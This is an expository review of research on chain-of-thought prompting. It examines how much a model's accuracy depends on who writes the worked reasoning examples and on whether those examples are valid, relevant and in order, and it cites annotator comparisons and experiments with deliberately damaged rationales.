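# How far chain-of-thought prompting depends on the quality of human-written reasoning steps

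## Chain-of-thought prompts and the quality of their written steps

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. The user places a few solved problems, with the reasoning written out, before the new one, and the model continues in the same way. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) and reported large gains on arithmetic word problems, which big models at the time often got wrong. They wrote most of the example reasoning by hand. Researchers have since disagreed about how far the gains depend on the quality of the human-written reasoning.

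Each solved problem, called an exemplar, consists of a question, a rationale (the steps that lead to the answer) and the answer. The best-known exemplar is about Roger and his tennis balls. The table shows it, slightly shortened, for three kinds of prompt.

| | Standard prompting | Few-shot chain-of-thought | Zero-shot chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same | None |
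| Rationale | None | Roger started with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. | None |
| Answer | The answer is 11. | The answer is 11. | None |
| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. How many are there? | The same | The same, followed by "Let's think step by step." |
| Model's output | The answer is 27. | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. | Steps of its own; a second prompt then extracts the answer |

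Standard prompting, which gives only questions and answers, produced the wrong answer, 27. When the prompt included the rationale, the model wrote out its own steps and reached the correct answer, 9. The tennis-ball example is only an illustration. For the maths experiments, Wei and colleagues wrote eight other exemplars of the same sort, including ones about trees in a grove and computers in a server room, and used them for all but one of the maths tests.

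None of this changes the model. Its weights, the numbers that training has settled, stay as they were, and the exemplars are just more text for the model to continue from. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that made prompting with examples popular, describes them as "conditioning" and stresses that no fine-tuning (further training) takes place. Xu, Banburski-Fahey and Jojic (2023), in *Reprompting*, put the point in symbols. Write x for a question, z for a rationale, y for an answer and K for the number of exemplars. Standard prompting draws an answer from

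p(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x)

and few-shot chain-of-thought draws a rationale and an answer together from

p(z, y | x₁, z₁, y₁, …, x_K, z_K, y_K, x).

The distribution p comes from the same frozen weights in both lines. The annotator, who writes the rationales, controls only z₁ to z_K. Xu and colleagues think those rationales can clarify the task and give the model a routine to follow on similar problems. The effect of a sloppy rationale depends on which of these functions matters more. It may still make the task clear, but a model that follows it as a routine would probably repeat its mistakes.

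### Doing without exemplars

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the exemplars. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. Then they fed the question and that reasoning back in, with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number that followed. The results below are for text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, on two sets of maths word problems, of which GSM8K is the harder.

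| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Standard prompting, 8 exemplars | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought, 8 exemplars | 93.0% | 48.7% |

On both sets, the one sentence achieves about 76% of the improvement over standard prompting that eight handwritten rationales do. Good writing could still affect more than the remaining quarter, because unsuitable exemplars can do worse than none. When Kojima and colleagues prompted the model with worked commonsense questions and then tested it on MultiArith, its accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 78.7% without exemplars.

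The zero-shot method still needed human writing, but only one sentence, and its accuracy depended on the wording. On MultiArith, "Let's think" without "step by step" gave 57.5%, and "The answer is after the proof" gave 45.7%. "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly less than adding nothing.

### The claim and what hangs on it

Several papers claim that the accuracy of few-shot chain-of-thought prompting depends on expert writing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, wrote that few-shot prompting's advantage over the zero-shot method "hinges on" hand-crafted exemplars. They cited an accuracy gap of up to 28.2 points between prompts written by different annotators on one of Wei's tasks. Xu and colleagues add that the writer must understand both the task and how prompting works. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for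 More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025) likewise states that handwritten prompts perform well but take a lot of effort and generalise poorly.

Zhang's and Xu's groups were each presenting an automatic replacement for human-written rationales, so they had some reason to emphasize how much work the writing takes. Wei and colleagues said a handful of exemplars takes minimal effort, and considered the work prohibitive only for fine-tuning, which needs a large set of rationales. Eight short rationales are little work for anyone who can do the arithmetic. The work becomes substantial if only an expert can write good rationales and every new task needs its own set. It increases further if each model needs its own set, and Xu and colleagues found that rationales that work well on one model may work poorly on another.

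If accuracy depends on how well the prompt is written, then scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, also partly reflect the prompt writer's skill. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. When each model got its best prompt instead of the usual fixed one, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the fixed prompt but trailed it by 78.4% to 80.6% with the best prompts. Both leads are smaller than the scores' error margins of around 3 points, so this reversal is weak evidence. The averages are more informative. Asking for reasoning steps, without exemplars, raised mean accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%,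 and adding automatically chosen exemplars raised it only to 66.3%. For these models, from 2024 and 2025, asking for steps mattered much more than adding exemplars.

### What "quality" can mean

People who disagree about whether the quality of a rationale matters are sometimes talking about different aspects of quality. The alterations in this table are invented.

| Property | What it requires | An alteration of the tennis-ball rationale |
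|---|---|---|
| Logical validity | Each step follows from what came before | "5 − 2 = 3, so he has 11." |
| Factual accuracy | The statements are true of the question and the world | "Roger started with 6 balls." |
| Relevance | The steps concern the things in the question and what it asks | "Maria had 4 pens and bought 7. 4 + 7 = 11." |
| Order | No step uses a result before another step supplies it | "5 + 6 = 11. Two cans of 3 make 6." |
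| Amount of detail | Enough steps, without padding | "5 + 2 × 3 = 11." |
| Wording | Same steps, different phrasing | "To begin with, Roger owned 5 balls…" |
| Answer format | The answer takes the expected form | "So, eleven." |

Validity and factual accuracy are easily confused. In one of Wei's exemplars, the question is whether a pear would sink in water, and the rationale gives the density of a pear as about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than that of water. If the figure were changed to 1.6 and the conclusion to "the pear would sink", the argument would still be valid, but its premise and conclusion would be false.

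Papers differ in what they mean by "coherence" and whether they count it as part of "validity". Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, use "coherence" to mean that the steps are in the correct order. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, use it to mean that earlier steps supply what a later step needs, and they treat validity separately. If a middle step is deleted, the next step is still valid because it follows from the question, but it is not coherent because a step it relies on is missing. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (2023) counts coherence as part of validity. A report that "validity" made little difference is therefore hard to interpret without checking what the experimenters changed.

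Detail is the hardest property to judge, because how many steps a reader needs is partly a matter of taste. *ReCEval* (2023), a method for scoring reasoning, treats repeated and redundant steps as faults because they bring the reader no closer to the answer. But Lee and Hockenmaier mention a step stating that a part of something is present in that thing, which one group of annotators marked as necessary and another as unnecessary.

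Changing one property of the written steps also tends to change others. To test the effect of style, one of Wei's annotators rewrote the rationales more concisely. In the paper's example, someone adds 20 computers to a server room that has 9. The longer version ends with a total of 29, while the concise one ends with 29 "new computers", though only 20 were new. The rewrite was meant to change wording and length, but it also made the rationale slightly less accurate.

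Answer format can change scores with no reasoning involved. Kojima and colleagues had text-davinci-002 answer yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset without writing any steps. It scored 12.7% with the closing phrase "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% with "The answer is". The scoring method can also distort results, as Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Flaw or Artifact?*, which tested seven models under 12 rewordings of the instructions. When a rigid rule scored the answers, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the answers were right in substance, the deviation fell to half a point. Hua's group varied only the instructions, but an experiment on rationales can go wrong in the same way if the altered rationales lead the model to phrase its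 answers in a form that the scoring rule misses.

### The danger of circularity

If someone tries forty rationales, keeps the five with the highest scores and calls them well written, then the claim that well-written rationales raise accuracy is true by definition.

In practice, researchers sometimes judge rationales by their final answers. Xu's method has a model generate rationales for training problems and discards 99% of those that end in a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to find a prompt that works, and Xu and colleagues test the result on new problems. But it can't show whether sound reasoning works better than unsound reasoning, because nobody has examined the reasoning. The 2023 survey *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* likewise lists answer accuracy among the measures of a rationale's validity. Lee and Hockenmaier call this kind of quality "utility", and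 they have good reason to separate it from the soundness of the reasoning. They report that on one set of olympiad-level problems, 51.8% of correct answers rested on flawed reasoning.

Choosing the prompt that scores highest is also unreliable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the evaluation conditions, especially when the evaluation is small.

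To avoid defining a rationale's quality by the model's score, researchers can have someone judge the rationales by a separate standard before any model uses them. They can also deliberately damage one property of the examples, hold the others as steady as possible and measure the effect. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) is a good example of the second approach. In its experiments on classification and multiple-choice tasks, performance barely fell when random labels replaced the correct ones in the examples, but the overall format and the range of possible labels mattered a good deal. Those examples had no rationales, and Zhang and colleagues doubted that the finding would carry over to prompts that do, where a mistake can occur between question and rationale or between rationale and answer.

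### Retained gain

Experiments of this kind need a common scale. The one used throughout is retained gain, the share of the improvement over standard prompting that survives the alteration:

retained gain = (accuracy with altered rationales − accuracy with standard prompting) / (accuracy with original rationales − accuracy with standard prompting)

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 20% with standard prompting, 60% with the original rationales and 50% with altered ones. The retained gain is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 75%. If the model scored 20% with the altered rationales, the retained gain would be zero, and they would be no better than no rationales. If it scored 10%, the retained gain would be −25%, and the altered rationales would be worse than none.

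Researchers often report a simpler figure, accuracy with the altered rationales as a percentage of accuracy with the originals. In the invented case that is 50/60, or 83%. This is higher than the retained gain of 75% but less informative, because it includes accuracy the model reaches without any rationales. Wang and colleagues state their main result this way. In their GSM8K experiment, the model scored 15.4% with standard prompting and 48.5% with the original rationales, so a prompt with no rationales would keep 32% of the performance on the simpler measure, whereas its retained gain is correctly 0%.

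The retained gain is unreliable when the original gain is small. If standard prompting scores 58% and the original rationales score 60%, a one-point change in accuracy moves the retained gain by 50 percentage points, and the standard error of a score near 60% on an 800-question test is about 1.7 points. The measure does not apply where reasoning in steps brings no gain. For example, Kojima and colleagues found that the step-by-step sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. Wang and colleagues chose their two tasks because chain-of-thought prompting was already known to help a great deal on them. This makes their measurements cleaner, but it also means their results apply most directly to tasks of that kind.

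## The same problems explained by different people

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested whether the writing of the rationales affected their method by having three people explain the same problems and comparing the scores. Annotator A, one of the paper's authors, had written the original rationales. Two other authors, B and C, independently wrote their own, with no guidance except to set down the steps that led to the answer. A also wrote the concise set mentioned earlier, which imitates the style of the solutions in GSM8K.

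The researchers made three more sets by randomly drawing eight GSM8K problems for each, all solvable in at most two steps. Crowd workers with no background in machine learning had written the solutions. These sets change the questions as well as the rationales, whereas annotators B and C changed only the rationales.

The model was Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. Each prompt was run with its exemplars in five random orders. The table gives the average and standard deviation of GSM8K accuracy across those orders.

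| Rationales in the prompt | Accuracy | Spread across orders | Gain over standard prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompting) | 6.5% | 0.4 | – |
| Annotator A | 14.3% | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Annotator B | 15.5% | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| Annotator C | 17.6% | 1.0 | 11.1 |
| Annotator A, concise | 11.1% | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Crowd workers, first set | 12.6% | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| Crowd workers, second set | 12.7% | 0.5 | 6.2 |
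| Crowd workers, third set | 12.6% | 0.7 | 6.1 |

Every set helped, but the best raised accuracy more than twice as much as the worst. The concise set produced 59% of the gain from A's original set, and C's produced 142%. Even with C's prompt, LaMDA solved fewer than one problem in five, while PaLM 540B, a larger Google model from the same year, solved 56.9% with A's.

Chance explains some of the differences. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 15% has a standard error of about one point. The 1.2-point gap between A and B could easily be luck, but the 3.3-point gap between A and C probably isn't. Reshuffling the exemplars also typically changed these scores by a point or less.

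The three sets of maths rationales, all printed in the paper, don't differ much. In one problem, Shawn has five toys and gets two each from his mother and father. A and B work out that he got four and add them to the five, while C adds two and then another two. On the server-room problem, only C spells out that Monday to Thursday makes four days. C's smaller steps may have helped, since the concise set did worst. But B often packs a whole solution into one sentence, and B's set still scored slightly higher than A's. One of B's eight rationales also contains an error that did no visible harm. On the server-room problem, it gives five as the number of computers installed from Monday to Thursday, though in the question five are installed each day.

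The concise rationales did worse than A's longer ones on GSM8K but better on three other collections of word problems: 38.7% against 36.7% on SVAMP, 48.0% against 46.6% on ASDiv and 59.6% against 57.9% on MAWPS. Problems in those collections need fewer steps, so the right amount of detail may depend on how long the new problem is. Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, found a similar pattern with very long rationales. Eight exemplars with nine steps each did better than Wei's on the long problems in GSM8K and worse on the short ones. Overall, they scored slightly lower, at 60% against 62%. Here too, the questions in the exemplars changed along with the number of steps.

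The crowd workers' sets gained less on GSM8K than the full-length sets by A, B and C, even though their exemplars came from GSM8K itself. Wei and colleagues took these sets as evidence that the method does not need writers who know machine learning. That seems fair, since all three beat standard prompting on all four maths collections. But we can't use them to compare crowd workers' writing with researchers', because the questions were different.

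### Where the writer mattered most

The same three authors also wrote rationales for non-arithmetic tasks. The next table compares their rationales on every task except GSM8K. The model is again LaMDA 137B, except on the robot-planning task, which used PaLM.

| Task | Standard prompting | A | B | C | Gap between best and worst writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (maths) | 29.5% | 36.7% | 35.2% | 37.5% | 2.3 |
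| ASDiv (maths) | 40.1% | 46.6% | 46.5% | 48.7% | 2.2 |
| MAWPS (maths) | 43.2% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 60.1% | 2.2 |
| Working out dates | 21.5% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% | 1.9 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 59.5% | 85.8% | 75.4% | 81.1% | 10.4 |
| Robot planning | 80.8% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 85.0% | 6.7 |
| Joining last letters | 5.8% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 68.1% | 9.4 |
| Coin flips | 49.0% | 99.6% | 77.5% | 71.4% | 28.2 |

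C has the highest score on every maths collection and the lowest on four of the five other tasks. These results don't show that some people write better rationales than others overall. The four maths wins are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each author wrote only one maths prompt, which was used for all four collections.

In the letter task, the model joins the last letters of the two words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Including rationales mattered far more here than who wrote them. C's rationales scored 9.4 points below A's, but both scored more than 60 points above standard prompting, and C's kept 87% of the gain from A's.

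In the sports task, the model judges whether a sentence is plausible, such as one in which a soccer player catches a pass in an American football championship. Annotator B's rationales retained 60% of annotator A's gain, and annotator C's retained 82%. Changing the order of the exemplars moved these scores by only 2 to 4 points, so order probably doesn't explain the 10.4-point gap between A and B.

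The gap between annotators was widest on the coin-flip task. A coin starts heads up, two people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to determine whether it is still heads up. Standard prompting did no better than guessing, which is right half the time. A counted the flips in each rationale, noted whether the number was odd or even, and used that to get the answer. With these rationales LaMDA was almost perfect. B's rationales produced 56% of the same gain over standard prompting, and C's produced 44%.

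Order mattered much more on this task for two of the writers, B and C. The standard deviation across the five orders was 0.3 points for A, 7.9 for B and 11.1 for C. For five scores to have a standard deviation of 11.1, the highest and lowest must be at least 20 points apart. C's prompt was worse on average and far less stable. With that much variation, the 6.1-point gap between B and C is too small to show that one prompt was better, but A's lead over both is too large for order alone to explain.

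Wei and colleagues suspect that several exemplars in a row with the same answer push the model towards that answer. That would explain why order matters on a yes-or-no task, but not why it hardly affected A's prompt. Perhaps A's steps determined the answer so clearly that the model didn't rely on the pattern of recent answers. Readers can't check this, because the paper prints B's and C's rationales for the maths problems but not for the coin flips.

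The coin-flip task is also an unusual test. Wei and colleagues call it a toy task, since the exemplars already contain the complete solution and the model only has to repeat it with new names. A clear template should matter more there than on a problem that needs a new plan. PaLM 540B could already solve the task with standard prompting, so there was almost no gain for the quality of the rationale to affect.

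Another case suggests that success can depend on who writes the prompt. In preliminary experiments, the researchers tried to get language models to reverse a list of five items. Two researchers could not write a prompt that worked, despite their best attempts, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If this account is accurate, a user who tried only the first two researchers' prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the task. But the account is two sentences long and includes no scores or prompts, so it is hard to know what the third researcher did differently. The third prompt may have contained better reasoning, or its format may have suited the way the model processes lists.

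### Two conclusions from one set of results

In the main text, Wei and colleagues call the method robust to different annotators and conclude that its success "does not depend on a particular linguistic style". In an appendix, they write that "prompt engineering still does matter", citing the coin-flip and list-reversal tasks. They added the appendix and the coin-flip comparison in the paper's third version. Their earlier evidence on annotators came from arithmetic, where the gaps between annotators are small.

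The two statements are compatible because the first is about whether rationales help and the second is about how much. Every set of rationales by A, B and C beats standard prompting on all nine tests, but the size of the gain differs between sets, and on some tasks the difference is large.

The main text's claim that every set won by "a large margin" is an overstatement. One of the crowd workers' sets gained 3.3 points on SVAMP. On the 120-question robot-planning task, C's prompt beat standard prompting by 4.2 points, or about five questions.

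The claim about linguistic style also goes further than the experiment supports. The three writers differed in their phrasing, the size of their steps and what they left out. Their similar scores on maths suggest that none of these differences mattered much there. But the experiment doesn't isolate style, so it can't show whether style contributed to the coin-flip gap.

### How 28.2 points became the standard figure

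A's 99.6% on the coin flips is 28.2 points higher than C's 71.4%. Zhang and colleagues cited this gap in October 2022. They contrasted it with the effect of exemplar order, which they put at under 2% in most tasks, and inferred that an automatic method would have to find both good questions and good reasoning chains.

The contrast is misleading because the coin-flip task is the main exception to the claim about order. On that task, results with C's prompt varied by at least 20 points depending on the order of its exemplars. The figure also can't support the point about good questions, because all three writers explained the same questions.

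A few months later, Shum and colleagues cited the same 28.2-point difference for a narrower claim. Drawing on educational psychology research on students' learning styles, they conjectured that models are also sensitive to the style of a rationale, and wrote that the difference verified this. It can't do so by itself, because nobody had shown that the coin-flip rationales differed mainly in style.

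Their own experiment found a much smaller effect. They rewrote eight GSM8K exemplars in what they considered a worse style, while keeping the order and the number of steps the same. In their experience, good style is formal and detailed, with explicit connecting words and few abbreviations, though they acknowledge that they have no rigorous definition of good or bad style. The originals beat the rewritten versions by 2%. By comparison, when they shuffled Wei's exemplars ten times, the lowest score was 3.3 points below the published average.

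The 28.2-point gap shows only that two people explaining the same questions can write prompts that score very differently on one model. It is the largest of nine gaps, whose median is 3.3 points. The comparison used three writers, all of whom knew what the method was meant to do. Most importantly, nobody independently rated the quality of the rationales. Calling A's coin-flip rationales better because they scored higher would be circular, and the same reasoning would make C the better writer on maths.

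### Later comparisons

No later study appears to have compared more than three human writers on the same exemplars. The few that come close mostly show the same pattern of small average gaps between writers, with an occasional large one.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) tested three handwritten sets of reasoning steps on GSM8K with PaLM 540B, which scored 56.5%, 54.6% and 54.0%. The model scored 17.9% with standard prompting in Wei's experiments, so the second and third sets retained about 95% and 94% of the first set's gain. The scores varied much less than LaMDA's on the same test, though it isn't clear whether three different people wrote the sets.

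The same researchers then had the model sample many lines of reasoning for each question and took the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. This raised the three scores to 74.4%, 72.1% and 70.4%, but the gap between the best and worst prompts grew from 2.5 to 4.0 points, so voting evidently does not remove the effect of the prompt. Varying the prompt was a poor substitute for sampling, as a vote over 40 different sets of prompts reached only 58.9%, compared with 74.4% for 40 answers sampled from one prompt. This suggests that the model tends to make the same mistakes whichever prompt it gets.

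*Chain of Code* (2023) includes a closer parallel to the original test. The paper introduced a method in which the model writes its reasoning as a program and simulates any lines that Python cannot run. In the test, three people who knew Python each wrote prompts for four reasoning tasks.

| Task | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out dates | 73% | 68% | 69% |
| Logical deduction | 64% | 54% | 43% |
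| Counting objects | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Reading a table of penguins | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 76% | 73% |

These writers are different people from Wei's A, B and C. The averages support the researchers' conclusion that their method is robust and doesn't need extensive prompt engineering, but the 21-point gap on logical deduction does not. Elsewhere in the paper, the model scores 49% on that task when it answers directly, 6 points more than with C's prompt. In Wei's tests every writer's rationales helped, but here C's prompt seems to have been worse than no reasoning at all, although C also wrote the best prompt for the penguin task.

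When the exemplars came from the other three tasks instead, the averages were 54%, 61% and 57%, and Writer A fell from first place to last. Evidently, a prompt that works well on its own task does not necessarily transfer best.

Ye and Durrett (2023), in *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared more sets of explanations than any study above, but a model wrote most of the explanations. They started with human explanations, mostly by crowd workers, and used OpenAI's code-davinci-002 to generate alternatives for the same exemplars. They kept only the alternatives that reached the correct answer, then drew 16 random combinations for each of four datasets. The table compares these combinations with the original human explanations.

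| Dataset | Lowest | Average | Highest | Human originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 57.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 61.9% |
| ECQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.6% | 74.9% |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 60.3% | 72.3% | 80.1% | 71.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 69.8% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The ranges somewhat overstate the effect, because the best and worst of 16 sets will differ by chance even if all are equally good. Still, 20 points on e-SNLI is a lot. The explanations in every set ended in correct answers, so checking the answers doesn't protect against a poor set. But e-SNLI is a doubtful test of the value of good reasoning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* reports that chain-of-thought prompting lowered PaLM 540B's accuracy there from 85.8% to 81.0%.

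It is unclear whether changing the writer would still matter on current models, though *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) offers indirect evidence that it would matter less. With identical prompts on a set of maths problems, its measure of fluctuation in model output was 0.65 for Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, and 0.38 for the newer Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.15 for Llama-R1-8b, a reasoning model, trained to reason at length before it answers. But a model wrote those prompts, so the experiment did not compare human writers.

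Wei's test lacked independent ratings, but these are not hard to arrange. For *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark that combines images and text, three volunteers separately judged 450 reasoning chains for correctness and quality. They found the quality generally high, and the researchers concluded that weak results with chain-of-thought prompts came from the models, not the exemplars. A model had written those chains too. To test the claim about expert writing, researchers would need similar ratings of chains by many human writers.

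## Prompts rewritten to be invalid, irrelevant or out of order

Wang and colleagues took prompts that already worked and damaged one property of the rationales at a time to see which properties matter. Comparing rationales by different writers can't show this, because the rationales differ in many ways at once.

The researchers used Wei's eight maths exemplars, lightly edited, and four exemplars for Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining several facts. They divided every rationale into two parts so that they could scramble or replace either part while keeping the other. The first part was the numbers and equations or, in the factual questions, the names of people and things, and the second was the wording around them.

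The table shows how one exemplar was changed. Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The question is how many are left. The rationales are slightly shortened here.

| Version | Rationale | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Leah had 32 and her sister 42. In total, 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, so 74 − 35 = 39. | 39 |
| Invalid | Leah had 32 and her sister 42. Her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more. They ate 35 and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 are left. | 39 |
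| Numbers out of order | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 32. In total, 74 − 35 = 39. They ate 35, so 42 are left. | 39 |
| Irrelevant numbers | Leah had 19 and her sister 31. In total, 19 + 31 = 50. They ate 29, so 50 − 29 = 21. | 21 |
| Wording out of order | After eating 32, they had 42 left. At first Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 35. In total, 74 − 35 = 39. | 39 |
| Irrelevant wording | Patricia will donate 32 inches of hair and wants 42 left. She has 35. She needs 32 + 42 = 74, so 74 − 35 = 39 more. | 39 |
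| Both out of order | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 left. At first Leah had 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister 35. In total, 42. | 39 |
| Both irrelevant | Patricia will donate 19 inches of hair and wants 31 left. She has 29. She needs 19 + 31 = 50, so 50 − 29 = 21 more. | 21 |

The invalid version first restates the question correctly, then finds a difference where it should find a total, and later subtracts an unexplained 6. Its arithmetic is correct, as is every other equation in the invalid maths prompt, but it has mistakes in what it calculates and why. The researchers made the irrelevant and disordered versions from the original rationales, not the invalid ones, so those rows don't combine invalid reasoning with the other changes.

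They ran the prompts on text-davinci-002, using 800 GSM8K problems and all of Bamboogle. They scored Bamboogle answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer.

| Rationales | GSM8K accuracy | Retained gain | Bamboogle F1 | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompting) | 15.4% | 0% | 20.6 | 0% |
| Original | 48.5% | 100% | 45.2 | 100% |
| Invalid | 39.5% | 73% | 39.4 | 76% |
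| Numbers or names out of order | 35.8% | 62% | 37.4 | 68% |
| Irrelevant numbers or names | 27.5% | 37% | 34.0 | 54% |
| Wording out of order | 25.8% | 31% | 32.1 | 47% |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8% | 53% | 29.4 | 36% |
| Both out of order | 23.1% | 23% | 33.8 | 54% |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0% | −13% | 23.9 | 13% |

Wang and colleagues report that invalid rationales achieve over 80–90% of the performance of the originals. This is the ratio of the scores, which is 39.5/48.5 (81%) on GSM8K and 39.4/45.2 (87%) on Bamboogle. Invalid rationales lost about a quarter of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on both tasks, keeping 24.1 of 33.1 points (73%) on GSM8K and 18.8 of 24.6 (76%) on Bamboogle.

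On GSM8K, that loss is too large to be due to chance. The original and invalid prompts produced different outcomes on 196 of the 800 problems, with the original right on 134 and the invalid one on 62. If validity made no difference, the split would be close to even. The researchers nevertheless cite the 62 as evidence that valid exemplars and correct outputs have no strong connection. On Bamboogle, the split was 14 to 6, which could be due to chance.

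### What the model copied

The model mostly did not copy the invalid reasoning in its prompt. When its answer was right, the steps it wrote were nearly always sound. It did copy other faults. When the prompt's rationales were irrelevant in both numbers and wording, 15 of the 20 outputs that the researchers read were irrelevant too, and many were about cats and dogs or passengers and buses. When the prompt's wording was out of order, so was the wording in 14 of 20 outputs.

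One possible reason is that the eight invalid rationales share no common mistake for the model to copy. The chocolate rationale subtracts instead of adding, while the tree-planting one divides by six workers who aren't in the problem. Irrelevance and disorder are easier to imitate because they appear throughout the prompt.

Order matters much less once the reasoning is complete. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that models could still extract an answer from a finished chain of reasoning after its lines were reordered, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even with all the words scrambled, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 77.67% on the AIME 2025 maths competition, compared with 0% when it had no chain. The experiment tested how well models extract an answer from existing reasoning, whereas a disordered exemplar affects how a model writes its own.

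### Validity against a single sentence

The 73% looks less impressive beside Kojima's results. On the same model, Kojima's scores for standard prompting and handwritten rationales nearly match Wang's, and the single sentence "Let's think step by step" gave 40.7% on GSM8K without any exemplars. Wang's eight exemplars with invalid rationales did about as well, at 39.5%.

The two studies may have used different test problems, so the 1.2-point difference means little. But together they suggest that most of the gain came from getting the model to write steps at all. Handwritten exemplars added about 8 points more, and making them invalid lowered the score by 9. Validity may therefore account for nearly all that good exemplars added beyond the request to reason.

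### The same prompts on other models

Wang and colleagues also ran the prompts on three more models: text-davinci-003, OpenAI's successor to text-davinci-002; Google's PaLM; and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further on worked maths and factual questions. The table gives GSM8K accuracy.

| Model | Standard | Original | Invalid | Both out of order | Both irrelevant | Retained gain, invalid |
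|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 23.1% | 11.0% | 73% |
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 24.1% | 16.4% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 92% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.2% | 64.5% | 101% |

On the first three models, irrelevant rationales were about as bad as having none. On Flan-PaLM, none of the alterations made much difference. The researchers think a model depends less on the exemplars when it has already learned more about the task, and Flan-PaLM is the clearest case because its training included worked solutions of this kind.

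The finer rankings are less consistent. On Bamboogle, text-davinci-002 did slightly worse with irrelevant names than with names out of order, while PaLM scored 47.7 with irrelevant names and 25.7 with names out of order. Scores on this 125-question test have a standard error of roughly 4 points, which is too small to explain PaLM's 22-point gap.

### Invalid reasoning on harder tasks

Critics objected that the early experiments covered only a few fairly easy tasks. In reply, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested invalid rationales on all of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which the best reported model had scored below the average human rater. Each task has about 200 to 250 questions and a prompt with three exemplars. The researchers rewrote the reasoning in every exemplar to make it invalid but kept the correct answers.

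In one exemplar, the model has to evaluate "not ((not not True))". The two inner negations cancel, leaving "not True", so the answer is False. The invalid rationale is that English doesn't permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" becomes "not True". Applying the same rule to the whole expression also gives False. In another exemplar, the rationale is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today must be 11/12/2018.

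Schaeffer and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Averaged over the 23 tasks, prompts with valid reasoning scored highest, prompts with invalid reasoning scored slightly lower, and both beat prompts that asked for the answer alone. The paper plots these averages without stating them, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the improvement remains when the reasoning is invalid. The researchers wrote each invalid example only once and never adjusted it to improve the score, so the result doesn't come from searching for bad reasoning that happens to work.

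This result is a good answer to the complaint that too few tasks were tested, but the average hides differences between tasks. The valid prompt did better on some and the invalid prompt on others. Codex's gains from chain-of-thought prompting also came largely from the algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions. Its gains on the natural-language tasks were mediocre or even negative, so there was little gain for invalid rationales to remove.

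While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published human-written rationales for at least three tasks already contained errors:

- In a multi-step arithmetic problem, −41 turns into −61 partway through a line. The rationale then gives −61 × −3 as 123, when it is 183. The final answer is right because −41 × −3 is 123.
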